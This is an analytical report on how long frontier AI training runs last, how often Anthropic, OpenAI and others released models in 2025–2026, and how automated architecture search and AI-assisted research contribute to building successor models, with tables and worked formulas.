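| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
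| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Training time depends on how much computation the model needs and how many chips the developer uses. OpenAI trained GPT-1 for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-3 needed far more computation but took half as long, because OpenAI could spread the work over a far larger system. GPT-4 used 68 times as much computation as GPT-3. Its run was 6.3 times as long, and its system did almost 11 times as much work per day. Falcon-180B, which came from a smaller developer, trained for twice as long as Grok 3 but used about one-ninetieth of the computation.

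Training runs may have stopped getting longer in 2023, at least among the largest. Six models in the full table used more than 10²⁵ operations (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1, Grok 3, Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B), and all six trained for between 89 and 104 days. If runs had kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have trained for about 182 days, twice as long as it did. Six models are too few to prove that the trend has ended, but they are the ones most like the systems that leading companies build now.

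The table has only three models from 2025, one of which is a weather-forecasting model, and none from 2026. It lists no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic models. Some of the durations are estimates, and GPT-4's appears to rest on the same kind of leaked information that Transformer cites. Developers that publish their training times may also differ from those that don't. Training runs at companies that don't publish them could have grown to six months or shrunk to six weeks, and these figures would not show it.

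### The longest sensible run

A longer training run lets a developer do more computation with the same chips. The argument against training for years is that chips and methods keep improving, and a run that starts too early has to use older ones.

Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date *T* and the developer can choose the starting date *s*. If the effective computation available per day grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run that starts at *s* gets an amount proportional to *e*^(*gs*) each day and stays at that level until the end. Over the whole run it gets

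*F*(*s*) = *e*^(*gs*) × (*T* − *s*).

A later start makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best date, take the derivative and set it to zero:

*F*′(*s*) = *e*^(*gs*) × [*g*(*T* − *s*) − 1] = 0, so *T* − *s* = 1/*g*.

Waiting one more day to start makes each remaining day more productive by the fraction *g*, but it removes one of the run's *T* − *s* days. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/*g* days. Anyone planning a longer run would do better to start later and finish on the same date.

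Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold a year. Dividing one year by the natural logarithm of 4.05, which is about 1.40, gives 8.6 months. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty at 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The optimum is quite flat, as the same formula shows for runs that all finish on the same day:

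| Length of run | Effective computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Extending a training run from six months to 8.6 adds only about 6% and occupies the chips for another two and a half months. A company with other uses for those chips has good reason to stop well before the theoretical limit, which may be why the largest known runs last about three months.

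Better algorithms are the main reason for the limit on the length of training runs. With hardware progress alone, the limit would be 40 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, it would fall to 5.7 months, so faster research makes long runs less attractive.

If Epoch AI's trend for leading language models continues, training times would reach the limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, computation will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. However, if runs have stayed near three months since 2023, run length has already stopped contributing to growth, and developers have made up for it with larger systems.

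The main empirical objection is that developers don't seem to plan this way. Across 95 past training runs, the average chip was about two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs did not use less efficient chips than shorter runs from the same year, although they would have if developers were trading run length against chip efficiency. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few months often brings no better hardware. The chips also keep their value after the run, which makes buying them late less wasteful than assumed in the argument. Some researchers who train open models said progress was too hard to predict to plan around.

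Epoch's researchers still defend the result as an upper limit. They accept that companies mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but that pressure makes runs shorter, so the upper limit still holds. They also expect that allowing for sudden jumps in hardware or methods would change the result little.

A more serious problem is that developers can upgrade a run while it is under way. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation because a company can, with some engineering work, add new chips partway through. Developers can also adopt some better methods during a run. GPT-4.5's team made changes during training that helped more than they expected. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*, trained for 296 days, about a month beyond the 8.6-month limit, and its engineers repeatedly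 altered the network instead of starting again. Developers lose less by starting early if they can add part of each year's progress to a run already under way. The 8.6-month limit is therefore a reasonable guide for a run with fixed methods, but too low for one that developers can keep improving.

### Why releases can come closer together while runs lengthen

Like the invented developer in the first section, OpenAI works on several models at once, so its releases can come closer together even as its training runs get longer. GPT-4.5 took about two years to build, while the four base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 came out about 12 months apart on average. If two years is typical, Little's law gives 24 ÷ 12 = 2 base models in progress at any time. With a third team, OpenAI could release a base model every eight months without shortening any project.

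The supply of chips limits this overlap most during training runs, since two simultaneous runs that each needed half of a company's chips would leave none for customers. But a company can do the year of design and smaller trials before a run like GPT-4.5's, and the months of testing afterwards, while another model is training. If the training run is the bottleneck, the company can therefore start a new one every few months even though each model takes two years to build.

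Reusing a base model has an even larger effect. When OpenAI announced GPT-1, it noted that the expensive month of pretraining "only has to be done once". In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with five more numbered versions in 259 days, ending with GPT-5.5, or one every 52 days on average. GPT-4's training run alone lasted almost twice as long as that average interval, but according to The Next Web, only the last of the five versions required a new base model.

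## Model variants released in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's main releases came 60 days apart on average in 2025 and 43 days apart in 2026. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the average fell from 80 days to 32. More than half of Anthropic's speed-up since mid-2025 came from adding another line of models rather than updating each line more often. Neither company publishes the build times that would show whether its engineers are working faster.

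### Releases by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's model lines, from least to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The tables below count models launched on the same day as one release. They leave out Haiku, OpenAI's "mini", "nano" and "Instant" versions, its models with public weights, and its "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer.

| Date | Anthropic's release | Days since the previous one |
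|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 |
| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 87 |
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
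| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 42 |

| Date | OpenAI's release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 72 |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 46 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 2 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 113 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
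| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 77 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| about 30 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | about 8 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | about 48 |

The release dates for Anthropic's models from November 2025 onward come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, except for Fable 5.2, whose date comes from Anthropic's *Announcements*. Anthropic's earlier dates and OpenAI's dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from a Romanian news report, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The date for GPT-6.1 Sol is approximate because Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* places its release at OpenAI's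 developer conference a few weeks after Astra.

Sullivan (2026) compared how often Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models in the two halves of 2026, in an analysis for *Fast Company* that the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* published in Arabic. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half and every 26 days in the second, as of 22 September. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51 over the same period. Sullivan counted eight flagship models from Anthropic that year and six from OpenAI.

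His OpenAI figures nearly match the table, which gives 44 and 51 days over the same periods. His Anthropic figures are harder to reproduce. By 22 September the company had released seven models in the Opus and Fable lines, or nine with the Sonnets, and neither total matches his count of eight. The average interval between releases fell from 36 days to 28 with the Sonnets included, and from 49 to 35 without them. Anthropic did speed up, though probably by less than Sullivan's figures suggest.

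OpenAI's slowdown did not last. Two more releases by 17 November brought its average wait between releases in the second half down to 42 days, slightly less than in the first. Most of the apparent slowdown came from the 77-day wait for GPT-5.6. For part of that time, the model was ready but OpenAI held it back at the US government's request, according to the newsletter mtslive in *7/9*.

Sullivan also found that the interval between wholly new flagships barely changed during 2026 at either company. He describes many of the other releases, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5, as repackaged earlier flagships, often at a new price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Opus 5.5 "a major step up from Opus 5" that costs 40% less to run. Both descriptions could be true, since a variant can be much better than its predecessor without a new base model.

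### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Other developers show no common trend. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 232 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after that. Gemini 4 Argon followed more than seven months later, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to October. In the meantime, Google updated its cheaper Flash models in May, July and September. It released three more Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, so measuring its pace in September would have given a very different result from measuring it two months later.

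Meta released no new language model for a year after Llama 4 in April 2025. It then released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, followed by version 1.1 after 92 days and version 1.3 no more than 55 days later. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, 144 days after V3.2, which was a longer gap than any between its releases in 2025, but V4.1-Flash came only 41 days after the previous update.

### Time in first place

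Epoch AI also measures how long each model stays at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. GPT-4 led for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 led for the second-longest time, just over three months.

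This measure depends on rivalry as well as speed. A model loses first place when any developer releases a better one, so more competitors of similar ability mean shorter stays even if each works at the same pace as before. The size of the lead matters too:

time in first place ≈ lead over the next developer ÷ rate at which that developer improves.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the next developer would need about seven weeks to make up a two-point lead and more than eight months to make up a ten-point lead. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, while Claude 2, released four months later, scored just under 120. GPT-4 therefore held the top score for so long partly because other companies were far behind.

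Going by the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes of first place. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 after two months. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time between the end of February 2024 and 9 June 2026.

Some changes in the lead are also uncertain because the score differences are so small. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, but the 90% confidence interval around each score is more than six points wide. With slightly different tests, GPT-4 might have kept its lead until GPT-4 Turbo came out 40 days after Claude 3 Opus.

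Customers switch models at a similar pace. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reported figures from the web-hosting company Vercel in which AI models had a half-life of about six weeks and most traffic went to models less than two months old. The half-life measures adoption rather than build time. Vercel's customers are mainly software developers, who can often switch models by changing a line of code, so a hospital or a bank may switch much more slowly.

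### How one base model becomes many variants

One way to make a variant is to continue reinforcement learning on a finished model. In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times and software gives each attempt a reward *r*. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

*A* = *r* − average reward for that task

Suppose the model writes four programs and only one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The successful program has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the one that worked. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can do only sometimes. Each round of training starts from the weights produced by the previous round,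 so a developer can release a new version whenever the improvement seems large enough.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, produces smaller and cheaper models. A more thorough form also copies the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. If the large model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to token *i* and the small one assigns *q*ᵢ, training reduces

loss = −(*p*₁ ln *q*₁ + *p*₂ ln *q*₂ + …).

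Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the large model might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the untrained small model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.75, and it falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the two sets of probabilities match. The small model learns the right answer and which mistakes are plausible, which is more than it could learn from the word "Canberra" alone.

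Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 six days after Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 nine days after that. Distillation could explain the short gaps, but so could separate teams training the three models in parallel, and the dates alone don't show which happened.

A company can even create a new product without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity can use Mythos. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also sent users' questions on some topics to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

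Effort settings also vary a model's behaviour by controlling how much a reasoning model writes before it answers, which affects quality and cost. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, so an answer with 2,000 tokens costs 8 cents and one with 50,000 tokens costs $2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, developers can change the effort from one message to the next on some models. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price.

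OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, which Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* likened to "good", "better" and "best". Output from the largest, Sol, cost five times as much as output from the smallest, Luna. A price change can also come with a real improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The new model must have used fewer tokens, because OpenAI cut prices by only 20%, or by 60% for input that its computers had already stored, so the same tokens would have cost at least 40% as much as before.

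### The shortest update cycles

Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing software, described a cycle measured in hours in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Cursor uses those decisions as rewards. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward is

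0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method works best with reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older version are responses to a different model's behavior. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

Few other models could improve this way. Tab does one narrow task for many people, who judge its work within seconds. A model that gives medical advice or runs a week-long research project doesn't get such quick, clear feedback. Cursor's cycle also doesn't include any pretraining, so it measures how fast a developer can adjust a model it already has. The K2 Team's 13.3 days of machine time for post-training is a better guide to the minimum time for a large general-purpose model.

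Software around a model can change quickly too. Users of Anthropic's desktop program can choose to get a new version about once a day, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. An update may add tools or change what information reaches the model, so people can notice different behaviour even though the weights are the same.

### Why the intervals became shorter

Much of the industry-wide release rate comes from the number of developers being counted. 凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news article, counts 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers reduces the interval to about six days. The same article describes a popular chart of Anthropic and OpenAI alone, on which the interval fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted from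 this trend that a new model would appear every day by early 2027. To reach that rate alone, the two companies would each have to release a model every two days, and neither is close. The number of developers can't be the whole explanation, though, because both companies' own intervals became shorter between 2025 and 2026.

Adding product lines has the same effect within a company. These are the intervals between successive models in each of Anthropic's lines:

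| Line | Starting from | Intervals in days |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku 3.5, October 2024 | 358, 357 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 130, 141, 133, 90 |
| Opus | Opus 4, May 2025 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Fable | Fable 5, June 2026 | 84, 69 |

Haiku has kept to a yearly schedule. Sonnet did not speed up until September 2026, and only Opus clearly sped up. At their average intervals for the rest of 2025, Opus and Sonnet together would produce a release every 54 days. At their 2026 averages, they would produce one every 40 days. Adding Fable shortens that to 26 days, which matches Anthropic's actual average since July. Fable, the new line, therefore accounts for about 14 of the 28 days cut from the interval, and for somewhat more than half of the proportional change.

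Faster building could still explain the improvement in Opus, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic reports that Claude leads a growing share of its development work, and 凤凰网 treats this as the reason for the frequent releases. But intervals between releases can also shrink because projects overlap. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that on the day of the GPT-5.6 release, one outside tester wrote that he had been using it "for months". If he meant at least two months, a working version existed by about two weeks after the release of GPT-5.5, so the 77 days between the two releases can't have been the build time.

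TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, as June 2026. Fable 5 came out early that month, so Anthropic almost certainly trained Fable 5.2 on newer text rather than only changing a setting or a price. Fable 5.2 was released at most about five months after its cutoff. That is quick, but it is consistent with either a few weeks of continual pretraining or a whole new base model.

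Pretraining and releases can also follow different schedules. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* points out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months. Customers may not notice the six-week delay until much later, because Anthropic can keep making variants of its existing base models.

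Companies also choose when to release a finished model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 28 days after GPT-5.1, following an internal "red alert" about Google's progress. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, confirmed the alert but denied that it had brought the release forward, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all the companies were speeding up and attributed the latest burst partly to people returning from their summer holidays, according to 凤凰网's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，"模型疲劳"问题凸显* (2026).

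The analysts Sullivan consulted mostly pointed to commercial reasons. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said that companies time releases to keep market share, win business customers and influence investors. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to show that their spending repeatedly produced improvements. These explanations fit the clusters of releases well. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in February 2026 and again in September, which would be unlikely if engineering alone set the dates. The explanations fit the longer trend less well, because a company can release early only what it has already built.

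The evidence is strongest for the growth in products and developers, although some individual lines have also sped up.

### Why published counts disagree

Writers differ on which models to count. Segreto gives an average of 35 days between OpenAI releases in 2026 up to mid-July, while Sullivan gives 46 days for the first half of the year. The table above lists too few releases to produce an average of 35 days, so Segreto probably counted some smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4 mini in March or GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

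The average time between releases also depends on which gaps are counted. Anthropic made six releases from 5 February to 30 June 2026, and the five gaps between them average 29 days, which is also Segreto's figure. Including the 73-day gap before the first of these releases raises the average to 36 days. Neither method is wrong, but a comparison between years is misleading if it leaves out the long gaps that span the new year.

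Even a model's release date can be ambiguous. The newsletter codingwithroby reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. Using the earlier date would shorten the interval before its release from 77 days to 64. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. Epoch AI's table dates a model named "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to January 2024.

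Lists can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Release notes* had no entry for Fable 5.2 on 30 November, three weeks after its launch, so a count based only on that page would miss the company's top model. Meta had already released Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 when Segreto wrote in July 2026 that the company had released no frontier language model for fifteen months.

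## AI systems that help build their successors

Developers now use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for better designs for the next models. If each model speeds up work on its successor, build times could keep shrinking. The measured effects are still small. Automated searches have found better architectures for small models, and one has cut a large model's training time by about 1%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

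### Architecture search before language models

Automated design of neural networks is slightly older than the transformer. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For image recognition, the controller chose the number of filters (small grids of weights) in each layer of a convolutional network, along with their height and width. Software then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images outside the training set.

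The accuracy determines a reward *R*, and the controller's weights change in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × slope of ln *P*,

where *P* is the probability the controller had given to its own choices and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards, so choices that beat the average become more likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks in total, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor. The best final network misclassified 3.65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A comparable human design misclassified 3.74%, and the best human design 3.46%. The controller's own best design had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after the researchers added 40 filters to each layer.

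Two surveys disagree about how long the search took on 800 processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019) reports 28 days. A single processor would need about 31 years to do the same work by the first estimate, or 61 by the second.

Most of that time went into training networks from scratch, and their weights were then thrown away. A 2018 method called ENAS avoided this by training one large network that contains every candidate, so each candidate starts with weights that are already partly trained. If each of ten layers has four options, there are more than a million possible networks but only 40 sets of weights to train. But the shared weights have to work for many candidates, so a candidate's score may differ from the score it would get if trained on its own.

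Little of this work seems to have reached leading language models. Zoph and Le also searched a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ recurrent cells for one better than the LSTM. The best one they found predicted text better than earlier networks on a small standard test, but it raised the score of Google's translation system by only 0.5 BLEU points. Seven months later, the smaller version of the transformer beat that system by 2.7 points. The search could not have found the transformer, because the space contained only recurrent cells.

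Automated search did find one small component that is now widely used. In 2017 Google researchers, again including Zoph and Le, searched for a better unit function *f* and chose *x* ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which others had also proposed by hand. Meta's Llama models and many later ones use a version of it in their feed-forward layers. As far as published accounts show, people designed the larger changes, such as mixtures of experts and sparse attention.

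### AlphaEvolve

A language model can write any program, so a search that uses one doesn't need a fixed menu of parts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve existing code:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
2. The software selects one earlier program to modify and others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
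3. A Gemini model answers with edits. A fast version of Gemini supplies most of the suggestions, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The software runs the edited program on easy tests and continues to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. It stores the program and its scores in a database that keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers. Then it returns to step 2.

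FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of model answers for one problem and could change only 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of answers and can change hundreds of lines. It can also use about 100 hours of computing to test each program, enough to train a small network.

Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that its AI system of the same name had found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini. This made the multiplication 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a little less than a day in a 90-day run. These figures imply that the multiplication had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

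The effect on engineers' time was larger. Google DeepMind says optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. It also claims a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a widely used attention routine, and says a new scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These are all the company's own figures.

Google measured the gains in Gemini's training on the large model itself, which showed that they held at large scale. A routine that does the same calculation faster is also easier to carry over between model sizes than a new architecture, whose advantage at one size may disappear at another. AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it works only where software can score the result automatically.

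### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions, searches for new architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, started it from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Simple linear attention adds every new item to its running table. DeltaNet first works out what the table already gives for that item's key and then adds a correction. With single numbers in place of lists, the update is

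*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ + *β* × *k*ₜ × (*v*ₜ − *k*ₜ*s*ₜ₋₁),

where *k* is the key, *v* the value to store and *β* the size of the step. This is the error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, applied at every token.

Each round begins with one of the ten best designs so far. A language model receives that design, four other good ones and relevant lessons from about 100 research papers. It then writes the code for a new design and explains the design. Other models reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain obvious errors. The software trains the network, and a debugging model repairs the code if it crashes. Finally, a model compares the result with closely related designs and records what seems to have made the difference.

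The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. Two measure improvement over DeltaNet, one in prediction error and the other in test results. The third is a language model's grade for qualities such as novelty, simplicity and efficiency.

The search ran in three stages, so that most of the designs cost very little to test:

| Stage | Weights in each model | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that beat DeltaNet |
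|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | 5, on average score |

The whole project took about 20,000 processor-hours. In the final evaluation, the best design scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 tests. Mamba-2, a leading human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

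Eight of the 14 tests behind those gains had also guided the search. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on these eight, but by only 0.29 on the six new tests. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet designed by humans, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly chance.

The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet had less computing time. With equal time, it could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed much of the gap.

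The search also limited how large an improvement it could find. A faulty design can seem excellent if it gives the network access to the token it is supposed to predict, so the software discarded any design whose prediction error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This rule could also discard a real breakthrough. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a transformer trained with as much computation as the exploration models has a total prediction error about 13% below an LSTM's. A search that started from the LSTM and used the same rule would therefore have discarded the transformer.

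### Searches in 2026

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to training data and training algorithms as well as architectures. For architectures, it reports 1,773 rounds and 105 designs that beat DeltaNet. ASI-Arch reported exactly the same numbers, so the architecture result probably comes from the same search and isn't independent confirmation.

A clearer successor came in October 2026. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up a team of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a written background in a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and kept private notes on its own work. In each round, the software chose the agent with the highest value of

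average reward + *c* × √(ln(all rounds) ÷ rounds by this agent),

with recent rounds counting for more. The second term favours agents that have had few turns, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. The chosen agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer human design. Two reviewing agents checked the proposal, and a further agent wrote the code. The team had 80 rounds and trained 63 designs with about 150 million weights each.

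The best design adds a short list of numbers, the same for every query, to the running table. The two make a joint prediction, and the list corrects the error first. If the right value is 10, the list contributes 2 and the table contributes 3, the error is 5. If the list corrects half of it, the table has to learn only the remaining 2.5. An earlier version updated the table first, which improved word prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent noticed this in the shared results and reversed the order.

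The team then trained the winner, Context-First DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion weights:

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning, % correct | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
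| Finding planted facts in a text, % correct | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was still ahead at the larger size, and this comparison is fairer than ASI-Arch's because all the models used the same amount of computation. But its lead in finding planted facts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while in reasoning it went from slightly behind to 1.9 points ahead. Because the results changed so much between these two sizes, they are a poor basis for predicting how the design would perform at a third.

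Both projects stopped far below commercial scale. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the largest test by Liu and colleagues used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. The final ASI-Arch models used even less.

The design a search finds also depends on what its score measures. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only word prediction, the winning design did much better than the main search's winner on one prediction test but worse on reasoning and retrieval. A safety property could likewise be lost in an automated search if the score doesn't include it.

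### What companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI now does part of their research. Almost all the evidence is self-reported.

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains an AI model. They made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The models have become much better at optimising code, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times faster. A test program can contain a lot of waste, whereas specialists have already spent years tuning the code for large training runs. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up is probably closer to what is still possible in that code.

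Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If the work Claude led had previously taken 26% of the total time and now took none, the whole would be finished about 1.35 times as fast. The estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling. Some of what Claude leads may also be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

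The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and internal systems, and Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* repeats the figure. If programmers spend most of their time deciding what to build and checking results, having Claude write the code saves little time.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about the difficulty of the tasks and includes no figure for how much sooner OpenAI finishes a model.

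Xataka reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, partly credited AI that improves itself for the quality of Gemini 4 and for faster releases. He didn't explain how it works, and he said that much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports a similar claim by his colleague Logan Kilpatrick, who pointed to Gemini versions released only weeks apart. However, the time between releases is weak evidence of how long a model takes to build. Kilpatrick also called Gemini 4 the company's largest pretraining run so far, which could explain a better model even if AI did not help build it.

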